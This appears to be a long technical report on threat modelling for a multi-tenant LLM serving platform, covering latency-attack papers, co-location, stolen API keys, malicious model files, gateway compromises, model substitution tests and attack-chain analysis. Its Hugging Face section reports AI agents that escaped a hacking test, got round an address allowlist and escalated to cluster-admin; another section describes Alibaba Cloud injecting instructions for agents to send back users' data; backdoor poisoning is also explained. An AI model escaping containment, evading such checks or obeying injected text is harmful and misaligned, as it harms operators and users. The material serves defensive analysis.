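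| ADSD (July 2026) | Offline copies of both models that the service uses | Answers took 62% longer on maths problems and 142% longer on coding problems | GPU time to find a suffix, then ordinary token prices |

**Fill and Squeeze.** Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long answers alone often do little harm to other tenants. Engines such as vLLM use continuous batching, which lets a new request start as soon as any running one finishes. In one test, other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token, even when 50–75% of requests were malicious.

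This protection fails when GPU memory runs out. Each answer in progress has its own KV cache. If the next request in line doesn't fit, vLLM by default also holds back the smaller requests behind it. It may also interrupt a running answer, discard its cache and recompute it later. Fill and Squeeze first fills the memory with long answers, then adds small requests to force repeated interruptions. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is because its own tokens arrive more slowly as the cache grows.

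The large slowdowns in the table were measured on one GPU running vLLM with default settings and no per-tenant quotas. Wang and colleagues also observed a production deployment with two copies of a model, but they didn't attack a live service. Their method identified the correct range of memory use 68% of the time in that deployment, compared with 87% in the laboratory. Their results also show that an ordinary length attack can do serious harm once memory is full. One such attack raised the average wait on the third model to 13 seconds, more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain-text prompts.

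*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for short prompts that produce very long answers, using only the length of each answer as feedback. It then sends the prompts slowly enough to stay within ordinary rate limits. On a server with four older consumer GPUs, ten requests a minute exhausted the memory after about 80 requests, and many requests then failed.

The researchers sent only limited trial queries to commercial services, so the fall to 1% was measured on private machines. Some of those machines were underpowered, but a server with eight data-centre processors also collapsed under the attack when its only defence was simple detection of repetitive text. Prompts made for one model mostly failed on unrelated models but often worked on models tuned with the same data, so an attacker may have to search for new prompts when the provider changes its model.

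**ADSD** attacks speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. In normal use, the large model accepts most of the drafts, which saves time. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a short suffix that makes the small model confidently propose tokens that the large one rejects. Accuracy on maths problems fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%, so the answers would give little sign of an attack.

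Multiplying average times by average speeds suggests that the maths answers were only about 4% longer, so a tenant who pays by the token would pay about the same and the provider would bear the cost of the extra GPU time. On coding problems, answers appear to have grown by about two-thirds, so length accounts for much of the 142%. Success on those problems also fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, which makes the attack easier to notice. The researchers argue that the attack would also slow other tenants whose requests share a batch, but these figures cover only answers to prompts with the suffix. A provider that serves a public model with a public draft model gives the attacker the access this attack needs.

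### Getting a place beside a victim

Autoscaling also determines which machines a tenant's work runs on. Serverless platforms assign a machine to every new copy of a customer's code, and researchers have measured how far an attacker can influence that assignment.

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, tested Google Cloud Run in three US data centres, with one account as the attacker and two as victims. Cloud Run tends to place each account's containers on a certain group of machines, so launching many containers was an unreliable way to share a machine with a victim. In four of the six combinations of victim and data centre, none of the 4,800 attacking containers did so. In the other two, they shared machines with 81% and 100% of the victim's containers, because the two accounts happened to have similar groups of preferred machines.

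When a service is in heavy demand, Cloud Run spreads it over additional machines. The researchers exploited this by creating demand for their own services. On average, they then shared machines with 61–100% of the victim's containers, depending on the account and data centre, and always with at least one. They estimated that the attack cost $23–27. In the largest data centre, they found at least 1,702 machines, and the attack occupied 904 of them at once. They reported the problem to Google in August 2023, and Google may have changed its placement rules since.

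An attacker who shares a machine with a victim must still extract the victim's data, but this can be quick. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) describes an attack from a neighbouring container that watches how the victim uses the processor's cache. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number used to make digital signatures, in 19 seconds on average.

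Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, extended the work on placement to open-source platforms and Microsoft's Azure Functions, where they also placed code from one account beside another's. Some schedulers save start-up time by putting functions that need the same software packages on the same machine. An attacker who knows which packages the victim uses can request the same ones to try to land on the victim's machine. Dedicated servers prevent this, but the cheapest cost $323 a month at Amazon and $444 at Microsoft, more than ten times as much as running the same workload on a serverless platform. Shao and colleagues instead propose "soft" isolation, in which the scheduler keeps different users' code apart without giving each user a dedicated server.

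These studies cover ordinary processors, so their success rates don't transfer directly to GPU clouds, but scaling probably increases exposure there in the same way. Suppose the example service's GPU cloud lets customers share eight-GPU servers, and an attacker has a foothold on 5% of them. With 10 GPUs on two servers, the chance that the service shares at least one server with the attacker is 1 − 0.95² = 10%. With 100 GPUs on 13 servers, it is 1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%. An attacker who can send the service enough requests can cause that growth. If the GPU cloud rents out only whole servers, both probabilities are zero, though there is still a risk from servers that pass from one customer to another.

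### The key thefts of October 2026

Attackers who steal a key don't need to craft clever prompts or share infrastructure with the victim. In October 2026, at least nine companies that host models, code or agents for developers disclosed security incidents, according to Read and McCarthy (2026) in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. They added three more companies to the count in early November. Both work for Wiz, which sells security products and so benefits when such attacks cause alarm. However, the count is based on incidents that the companies disclosed or others reported publicly, and the details of the stolen keys come from activity that Wiz observed itself.

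No single flaw or supplier explains all the incidents. Three companies traced theirs to stolen credentials, and an overlapping group of three saw signs of an agent swarm. According to the public reports, the intruders looked for secrets that customers had stored on the platforms, especially keys to AI services. A provider's key can therefore leak from a company that has no contract with the provider. In the example service, the reseller might keep its API key on such a platform.

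Wiz followed two stolen keys. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, then made between 14 and 120 calls a day to check that they still worked. Four days after the first test, someone began using one of the keys heavily on Bedrock, Amazon's service for models from many companies, making about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, or more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded. Amazon's limits throttled only about 6% of the calls, because the key's permissions allowed global routing, which spread them over many regions.

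A limit that applies separately in each region doesn't cap the total spending on a key. The tenant could have restricted the key to the regions it used. It also had four days of warning. A spending alert would probably have missed the 120 calls, but an alert for calls from an unfamiliar address would have been more likely to catch them.

Read and McCarthy link the thefts to brokers who resell access to stolen accounts, a practice known as LLMjacking. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw losses of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These are the worst cases, not typical ones, and Google has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells security services. Attackers commonly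 got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, including keys left in public code repositories.

### Caps, quotas, admission control and reserves

A provider can limit the damage in several ways. The table assumes that someone steals the hospital firm's key and tries to hold the example service at 100 GPUs for a full day. The firm normally uses two.

| Measure | Extra GPU bill that day | What tenants experience |
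|---|---|---|
| None | $6,480 | A slow five minutes, then normal service if 100 GPUs are enough |
| Hard cap: everything stops at $1,440 | $720 | No service for anyone after 4.8 hours |
| Soft cap: the service returns to 10 GPUs in time to spend $1,440 that day | $720 | After 2.7 hours, all tenants compete with the thief for 10 GPUs |
| Quota: at most 12 GPUs' worth of work for the hospital firm | $720 | The firm competes with the thief for its quota; other tenants notice little |
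| Admission control | Depends on how much of the thief's traffic it recognises | Some legitimate requests may wait or fail |
| Reserve: four GPUs that only the hospital firm can use | No limit by itself; two idle GPUs cost $144 every day | Protects the firm from other tenants' floods, but not from a thief with its key |

**Spending caps.** The hard cap limits the provider's loss, but it lets an attacker who could otherwise only waste money cause an outage of more than 19 hours by sending traffic for just 4.8 hours. The hospital firm might cope with four hours without transcripts, but probably not with 19. The 2015 survey warned that limiting the number of machines can make a company lose business.

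A soft cap costs the same and keeps the service running, if slowly. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes a version that normally allows up to five copies of a web server. When it detects an attack, it reduces the maximum to one and sends the suspicious requests to decoy servers that don't scale. Any such rule needs a reliable detector, since a false alarm during a rush of real customers would remove capacity when they need it.

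A quota for each tenant confines the damage to the tenant whose key has leaked, but it has to count the resource that is scarce. ThinkTrap stayed within a limit of ten requests a minute, so a limit on requests alone would not stop it. Counting output tokens is better, and Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how much KV cache memory one customer can occupy. Limits on the length of each answer are less reliable. In Li and colleagues' test on consumer GPUs, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and 256 tokens still left the service slow. The service stayed stable only with a limit of 128 tokens, which is too short for most work.

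An attacker can also spread its requests over several accounts. If each account could submit enough work to occupy 12 GPUs, eight accounts could take up the extra 90. The quota should therefore apply to the person or company that pays. The reseller also needs a quota for each of its customers, or one of them could use up the whole allowance.

**Admission control** means deciding which requests to accept, and in what order, before they affect the autoscaler. *SPARK* (2026) scores traffic for legitimacy as it enters the network and uses the scores to protect scaling decisions. It reports shorter scaling delays and fewer timeouts, but the part that predicts demand has yet to be fully implemented and evaluated. The defence in the thesis on the Yo-Yo attack similarly slowed down users with low trust scores. Misuse of a stolen key is harder to catch this way, because the key is valid and the prompts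 may be ordinary.

Reordering requests can help even when the provider can't identify the attacker. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a turn of, for example, 1,024 tokens and then sends it to the back of the queue. The scheduler kept the service running against a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate users who needed long answers, and several simultaneous attackers could still clog the queue. Letting small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit in memory would remove most of the waiting caused by Fill and Squeeze, but tenants with long documents might then wait indefinitely.

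**Reserved capacity.** Reserved GPUs are already running when a flood begins, so they are useful for a tenant that can tolerate little delay. Reserving all 100 GPUs would remove the start-up delay for every tenant, but would cost an extra $6,480 a day, the same as the extra daily cost of a continuous attack.

For the example service, a quota for each tenant is the best first step because it limits the bill without letting an attacker stop the whole service. The provider can add a soft cap in case several keys leak at once, and offer the hospital firm a small reserve if the firm will pay for it. A hard cap makes more sense on a tenant's own account for experiments, where an outage does little harm.

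### When scaling lowers the risk

Bremler-Barr and colleagues describe an attack on autoscaling but still call autoscaling an important line of defence. When scaled to its limit, the example service costs $270 an hour more than usual to run. Absorbing a flood is cheaper than letting the service fail if an outage would cost the provider and its tenants more than that per hour and the flood lasts longer than the five minutes that new GPUs need to start.

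Extra capacity can also make an attack fail. When Wang and colleagues spread one model over more GPUs, the Fill and Squeeze attack did less damage with four than with two, and had no effect with eight because the attacker could no longer fill the memory. They kept the attack's strength fixed, so a stronger attack might have worked against eight GPUs. They also added memory to a single copy of the model, whereas many autoscalers add separate copies.

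If a flood of requests needs more GPUs than the automatic scaling limit of 100, the provider pays the extra $270 an hour and its tenants still get slow service. Scaling also doesn't exhaust an attacker who resells stolen access, because each added GPU gives them more capacity to sell.

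## Modelling training and serving pipelines that cannot be inspected

A provider can watch its GPUs start and stop, and a tester with two accounts can find out whether they share a cache. Neither measurement reveals what a supplier trained into a model, or who reads a prompt after the gateway accepts it. An opaque pipeline hides different things from different parties, and the threats vary accordingly:

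| Hidden part | Who can't see it | In the example service | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own steps | Customers | How the provider runs the base model and who has access to prompts | A cheaper or altered model, changed replies, excessive permissions, flaws that only the provider can fix |
| What an upload will do | The provider | The model developer's files | Code that runs when the provider loads the files, theft of secrets from the machine that does so, hidden behaviour in the model |
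| The inside of a component from elsewhere | Provider and customers | The base model's training, the gateway's software libraries | A planted change that reaches everyone who installs the component |

The remedies also differ. A customer can test the provider from outside or demand evidence, and a provider can confine a customer's upload to a machine where it can do little harm. When a component comes from a third party, the customer and the provider both depend on what they can learn about its origin.

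### Why an upload can run code

Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python programs have long saved models with pickle, a method that records the steps for rebuilding the saved objects. The program that loads the file carries out those steps, and a step can call other functions on the machine, so whoever made the file can decide what the loading program does.

Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in a library of image models. Loading a malicious checkpoint, or saved model, could run the attacker's code with the permissions of the program loading it. The advisory lists user interaction as a condition because somebody has to open the file. A platform that accepts uploads routinely opens strangers' files, so an analyst should treat that condition as already met.

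Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and simple labels, but a model also comes with a configuration file that specifies the kind of model to build. Some models include their own Python code to build it. Developers can refuse this code by turning off the "trust_remote_code" setting. According to VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, a flaw in the widely used Transformers library (CVE-2026-4372) let a configuration file run code during an ordinary load even with the setting off. Until version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw, a threat model that listed the setting as a complete defence would have been wrong.

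Datasets can run code for similar reasons. A platform usually converts an uploaded dataset into a standard format. To handle unusual files, the converter may accept a loading script from the uploader, fill in templates or follow references to data stored elsewhere. Each of these features gives the uploader some control over what the converter runs or reads. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) concludes that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment, which needs the same controls as a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests developers' code.

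The example provider should therefore first load the developer's files on a disposable machine with no credentials, no other tenant's data and no route to the internal network. It can then copy only the weights into the service. If the files contain malicious code, that code runs on the disposable machine, where there is nothing valuable to steal.

This precaution doesn't reveal how the model behaves. A backdoor can exist entirely in the weights, where a scanner that looks for code won't find it. It would harm the developer's own customers most, but the provider would share the risk if it let the model's output trigger actions, such as calls to internal tools.

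### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and datasets, left a conversion step exposed to intruders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing pipeline. Elastic, a security software company, explains that one weakness revealed files from the machine that did the conversion, including its secrets, and the other let the intruders run code there. The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities.

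One existing defence, a list of permitted web addresses, blocked the agents when they first tried to make the converter contact a cloud service that issues credentials. They then turned to files on the machine itself, which the list didn't cover.

The converter ran on a production Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes can check each new pod against a set of rules, called an admission policy, before accepting it. Forkast reports that no such policy stopped the agents from creating a pod with administrator powers over its node. Permissions were also too broad. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face acknowledging that one stolen system credential "was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The agents spread to several clusters and made about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July.

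Hugging Face detected them with a language model that sorts security alerts and links related ones. Delinea notes that the system linked the signals correctly but failed to escalate them. The intrusion continued over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

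The damage to customers seems to have been small. According to Elastic's summary of the later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking challenges in five datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and verified that its container images and software packages were clean. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives far more technical detail than most companies publish, but customers still can't repeat the investigation and have to accept its result.

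An analyst who had assessed the converter's value by what its credentials could access might have noticed the problem beforehand. A converter needs only to read one dataset and write one result, so any further permission is useful only to an intruder.

### Permissions and flaws inside managed platforms

Managed platforms run customers' jobs under service identities, which are accounts for software instead of people. A customer decides which of its staff can start a job, but might never check what the job's identity can access. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes two resulting vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models.

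Vertex AI lets customers tune models with jobs that contain their own code. By default, the identity these jobs ran under could read, write and delete all the storage buckets in the customer's project and access all the project's tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A junior analyst whose only permission was to create tuning jobs could therefore have written a job that read every dataset in the project.

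Serving had a related weakness. The researchers imported a model with an altered container image into their own test project and deployed it. Their code ran under an identity with read-only permissions, which was enough to download the images of every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the adapters of tuned language models, even though Google's console disabled the export button for them. An employee who deployed a poisoned model from a public repository could have exposed the company's private models in the same way.

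Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells cloud security products, but Google accepted them and fixed both vulnerabilities. The researchers took models only from their own project, so their work isn't evidence that one Google customer could steal another's models. The risk is greater for a company that runs several tenants' models inside one project, because no project boundary separates those tenants. Giving each tenant a separate project would limit such a theft to one tenant's models.

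Customers had no comparable way to protect themselves against a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications. In September 2026, Microsoft disclosed that a critical function lacked authentication, so an attacker with no account could gain privileges over the network. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score and that there was no evidence of exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-85889) on its servers, and customers didn't need to act.

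Central repair worked well here, but no customer could have found the missing check through its settings or fixed it sooner. Microsoft's short description also omits which function was affected and how long it was exposed, so customers can't use it to work out whether their data were at risk. The hospital firm should list such flaws in its threat model as risks it can't fix. It can still limit the loss by storing less on the platform, keeping its own copy of access logs and asking the provider to commit to telling it about flaws that affected its data.

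### Gateways that see every prompt

A gateway between applications and models can read every prompt and reply. It may also hold the API keys for every model provider a company uses. Companies run gateways to control spending, and resellers run them to serve customers, so a prompt may pass through several before it reaches a model.

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 internet-exposed gateways running LiteLLM, the open-source software with the shared failure records. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from the setup guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) adds that 191 of those 294 had no key set and would have accepted any key. On the other 103, the operators had left the example key in place.

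The 9.6% applies to gateways exposed to the internet, where careless configurations are probably more common than on private networks. The figure is also out of date. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems, so nobody has a current rate. The operators of the 294 could have fixed the problem by setting a new key, without waiting for an update.

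A related flaw, CVE-2026-59821, lets an administrator run code with full control of the gateway's container. Wiz and LiteLLM's maintainers disagree about its severity. The maintainers rated it 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs an administrator's account, and their security policy excludes attacks that depend on a missing key. Wiz emphasised what the attacker gains. The low score is reasonable for a gateway with a strong key and trusted administrators, but on the 294 gateways any stranger could have acted as an administrator. An analyst should check that the conditions behind a severity score hold before using it.

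Microsoft (2026) described three real intrusions in August, each into a different kind of AI system:

- **A LiteLLM gateway.** The attackers copied keys and a database password from the running gateway, then used the password to reach a database of model providers' keys and of keys that the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency.
- **A RAGFlow server**, which finds documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers changed the application so that it sent them every new provider key that a customer entered.
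- **A Kestra server**, which automates workflows. The attackers searched neighbouring containers for secrets and mined cryptocurrency.

Replacing stolen keys is normally an early step in responding to a break-in, but in the RAGFlow case, anyone who entered a new key before removing the attackers' change would have given them that key too. Microsoft chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, and they don't show how often attackers compromise gateways. Microsoft recommends protecting gateways as strictly as the most sensitive stores of secrets, keeping their management pages off the internet, and giving each team its own key with a spending limit.

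Attackers are looking for such systems. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI software. Decoys measure attackers' interest, but not how often attacks succeed against well-run gateways.

Someone who controls a gateway may also change replies. According to Penligent, a security vendor, researchers at Obsidian Security demonstrated this in June 2026 after taking over a LiteLLM server. Agents that run commands face the same danger as when an attacker changes replies from inside a GPU cloud.

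### When the provider writes to the customer's agent

The operator of a service can also insert instructions, without any break-in. In December 2026, a developer found that ordinary requests to Alibaba Cloud were returning errors with a long English text instructing AI agents to send back the user's login name and internet address, the agent's model and task, and the instructions it was working under. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local Data* (2026), the company said it had meant the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending prompts as countermeasures.

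The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The technical tests come from one person's computer, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement confirms that it sent such prompts. The company's explanation is incomplete because it blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer could trigger the text with a single request. An earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's set-up as suspicious.

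The developer's connection to Alibaba Cloud was encrypted and had a valid certificate, which correctly identified the sender but did not guarantee that an agent could safely obey the message. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' terms, a provider can contribute to the input of any agent that reads its replies, including error messages. A customer's threat model should list that capability for every outside service its agents use. The customer can reduce the risk by having its software pass the agent only the expected fields of a reply and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach.

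### Testing for a substituted model

A provider that charges for a large model could save money by answering with a smaller one, or with a less precise copy of the same one. A reseller has the same temptation. Zhou and colleagues are right that a customer can't detect this from individual answers, but a customer with many answers can compare them statistically:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts and sends each to the service several times.
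2. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model with the same settings and prompts.
3. A formula measures how much the two collections of answers differ.
4. The tester works out how often two collections from the same model would differ by that much, and raises an alarm if the chance is below a limit, usually 5%.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that a simple comparison of the text of answers detected alterations to a model fairly well. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. An innocent change in numerical precision or settings can also alter the answers, so these differences don't prove that the providers cheated.

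If the hospital firm runs such a test every month with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the provider never changes the model. The firm could repeat any test that raises an alarm and complain only if the repeat raises one too. The yearly chance of a false complaint then falls to about 3%. But the chance of catching a substitution that a single test would detect 77.4% of the time also falls, to 60%, because both tests must detect it.

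A provider can also substitute the model for only some requests. If one answer in ten comes from the cheaper model, the difference between the two collections shrinks to a tenth of what full substitution would produce. Gao and colleagues' measure depends on the square of that difference, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are unreliable at detecting subtle changes and random substitution. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send just those to the genuine model.

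Some services report log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible token. These contain much more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) used them to detect changes as small as one step of further training, with answers only one token long. The method was about 1,000 times cheaper than earlier ones, so a customer could run it often. It works only where the provider reports log probabilities, and the provider could falsify them.

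All these methods need something to compare with. The model developer in the example service has its own weights, so it can test the provider properly. If the base model is secret, the hospital firm can only compare today's answers with last month's. This could reveal a change, but not whether the model was the promised one to begin with. A backdoor would probably go undetected too, since the test prompts are unlikely to contain its trigger.

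### Tainted components

Providers and customers can both miss a malicious change in third-party software they install. In October 2026, version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM contained code that stole credentials (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, 2026). The code used a startup hook, a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so even a program that didn't use LiteLLM could trigger it. SiliconANGLE (2026) described another compromised release that activated on installation and searched the machine for keys to cloud platforms and AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

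A provider can avoid many tainted releases by waiting a week or two before installing new ones, since other users may discover the problem first. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched. Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let strangers connect to the tools behind a gateway, and Wiz saw attackers exploiting it. The provider therefore needs separate rules for ordinary updates, which it can delay, and urgent security fixes, which it can install quickly after testing them on a machine without real credentials.

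### Writing an assumption as a capability

A threat model needs an entry for each component that nobody can inspect. Assuming the worst about all of them would put every attack in scope, and ignoring them would omit attacks like the LiteLLM theft. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose writing each assumption as a capability that an attacker might already have gained over the component before it arrived. The analyst can start with the strongest capability, arbitrary changes, and weaken it only for a stated reason. They accept three kinds of reason:

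- **provenance**, or records of where the component came from and what happened to it on the way
- **the producer's reputation**, such as that of a large AI company compared with an anonymous account
- **properties of the component itself**, such as wide use and study by independent researchers

For the example service, the entries might look like this:

| Component | Assumed capability | Reason for assuming no more | What would change the entry |
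|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An outsider could contribute to the training data | The file matches the one its well-known developer signed | Evidence that someone stole the signing key |
| Developer's uploaded model | The uploader can make arbitrary changes to the weights, but can't run code in the service | The provider copies only numbers from a disposable machine | A flaw in the software that reads the numbers |
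| New release of the gateway software | An attacker could make arbitrary changes | None until the provider has tested the release | A completed test and a waiting period |
| GPU cloud | Its staff could inspect GPU memory | Contract and reputation support no more than a low likelihood | Verified use of confidential computing |

These entries use the same terms as the rest of the threat model, so an analyst can compare them with what an attack requires. For example, under the base model's entry, an outsider can contribute to the training data, and any API customer controls part of the input. A backdoor attack requires only these two capabilities, so the analyst can't rule it out. Retraining the base model would be far too expensive for the example provider. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that a defender in this position can check the output against another source, such as a second model.

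Reputation is the weakest of the three reasons. LiteLLM was in about a third of cloud environments, according to Wiz's data, and wide use didn't prevent the tainted release. It may have made the software a more attractive target. Popularity is a better reason to trust a fixed model that researchers have studied for a year than to trust software that changes every week, because researchers haven't had time to study each new version. A large company's reputation is also better evidence of its resources than of whether a particular setting is secure, as the missing authentication in Azure AI Foundry showed.

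Two analysts using this method could still assign different capabilities to the same supplier, because the method makes their guesses explicit but doesn't ensure they are correct. However, a reviewer can test a claim such as "the file matches the signed release" by checking the signature, while "we trust this supplier" contains no claim that can be checked.

### What provenance, inventories, attestation and audits prove

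Suppliers offer several kinds of evidence in support of such entries:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | The holder of a certain key vouched for this file and its recorded origin, and nobody has altered the file since | Whether the ingredients were safe, the record was honest and the key was in the right hands |
| Bill of materials | Which components and versions the supplier listed | Missing entries, and whether a listed component is malicious |
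| Attestation | Which measured software started on particular hardware | Flaws in that software, and anything outside the measurement |
| Audit report | An auditor examined certain controls during a certain period | Systems outside the scope, and changes since the audit |

**Signed provenance** would stop an attacker who swaps a model file on its way to the example service, but not one who gets malicious code into the supplier's release process, because the supplier would then sign the result. For a model, the provenance record should reach back to the training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call for provenance that covers a component from creation to deployment. Even a complete record can't show how the training data affected the model's behaviour.

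A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a problem. On the day of the LiteLLM disclosure, a provider with an accurate list could search it for version 1.107.0 in minutes, but the list would have given no warning beforehand. A comparable list for a model would name the base model, adapters and datasets. It would not show whether a dataset contained a few poisoned examples.

**Attestation** can provide stronger evidence against model substitution than any statistical test. The measurement has to include a fingerprint of the weights, and the customer needs to get the correct fingerprint from a source other than the provider. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the measured machine, because otherwise a provider could show a valid report from one machine and answer from another. Under autoscaling, each new machine needs its own report, so the example service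 might have to produce dozens on a busy afternoon, and the customer's software would have to check them automatically.

Attestation verifies what the machine loaded, but not how the weights were produced, so a poisoned model would pass if it is the one the provider intended to run. Attestation also wouldn't detect a gateway outside the measured machine that reads prompts before passing them on.

An audit report covers people and procedures, such as who approves access to logs, which the other evidence can't show. The hospital firm should first read the report's scope, because an auditor may exclude subcontractors, which would leave the GPU cloud out of the provider's report. The firm should also check whether the auditor tested a control in operation or only confirmed that a written policy existed. A report could accurately describe a procedure for handling alerts and still miss the kind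 of failure that delayed Hugging Face's response.

If the hospital firm can't get evidence about who reads its prompts, its threat model should assume that the provider can inspect all of them. The firm can replace patients' names and numbers with codes before it sends a transcript, and restore the originals when the corrected text returns. It would then no longer depend entirely on a promise it can't check, although someone who read the prompts would still see medical details, and a rare disease might identify a patient.

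## Combining the threats, ranking them and judging the model complete

By this stage the example provider would have a long list of weaknesses, such as a cache without salts, a monitoring key that opens every tenant's logs, and model files that may contain code. An attacker can combine weaknesses, so the provider has to work out which combinations lead to something valuable and which of those to deal with first.

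### Why separate scores miss chains

Most companies rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores one flaw at a time from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, what privileges the attack needs and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. It gives little indication of where the attacker could go next. At one GPU cloud in the 2026 audit, several faults together let one tenant run code in another's workloads, although some of them, such as visible namespace names, would probably score low on their own.

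*Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which describes an AI agent for penetration testing, argues that "severity is a property of paths, not of findings". The agent keeps each flaw's CVSS score and calculates a second score for the path that the flaw opens. This second score is the CVSS score plus 2 points if the path reaches one of the organisation's most valuable assets, 0.6 for each high-risk step and 0.3 for each medium-risk step. A flaw that scores 5.0 alone but leads to the tenants' logs in two high-risk steps would get 5.0 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 8.2, which would raise it from medium to high.

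The designers chose these weights, and nobody measured them. They also make a longer path score higher, although every extra step gives the attacker another chance to fail.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, has a section on vulnerability chains, but an analyst has to find a chain before scoring it.

### Matching capabilities to attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues look for chains by comparing what an attacker could gain with what each known attack needs:

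1. For each stage of the model's life, list the assets and the capabilities that an attacker could gain over them.
2. Add the capabilities assumed over components from elsewhere.
3. Break each known attack down into the assets it involves and the minimum capability it needs over each.
4. Compare the two lists. If the attacker could meet every requirement, the attack is in scope, and the analyst records which flaws or assumptions make it possible. Otherwise, the analyst records which requirement the attacker can't meet.
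5. Choose countermeasures.

The Intel team has built software that automates the fourth step.

Their main example is a backdoor in an image classifier that keeps extremist advertisements off a website. The attacker adds harmless-looking images to the training data, each with a faint pattern and the label "benign". The classifier learns to associate the pattern with benign images. When the attacker later puts the pattern on an extremist advertisement, the classifier lets it through.

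To use a backdoor, an attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the inputs. For example, an attacker who has poisoned the training data but can't afford to buy advertising space can't use the backdoor.

An intruder in the storage system could alter existing images, while an outsider could only submit new ones. If the analyst recorded the intruder's stronger capability as the requirement, rather than the minimum capability needed, the comparison would miss the outsider.

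For an API customer of the example service, four comparisons might look like this:

| Attack | Minimum capabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a backdoor in the base model | Contribute to its training data; make limited changes to its inputs | In scope: the provider assumes that outsiders could contribute to the data, and customers write their own prompts |
| Confirm that another tenant sent a known text | Indirectly inspect that tenant's part of the KV cache | In scope until each account has its own salt |
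| Alter the weights in GPU memory | Make limited changes to the weights | Out of scope while customers can't run code on the GPUs |
| Read transcripts in the logs | Inspect the logs | Out of scope unless the customer gets the monitoring key |

The last row shows a gap in the published procedure, which compares the lists only once and so misses chains of attacks, such as stealing a key and then using it. An analyst can catch these chains by adding the result of each successful attack to the list of capabilities and repeating the comparison until it produces nothing new.

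The published check also pools all attackers' capabilities, so it could mark an attack as possible because an employee can meet one requirement and a customer the other, even if the two never cooperate. The Intel researchers advise analysts to note which attacker gains which capability, so analysts can fix this by running the check separately for each attacker, and again for any pair who might plausibly work together.

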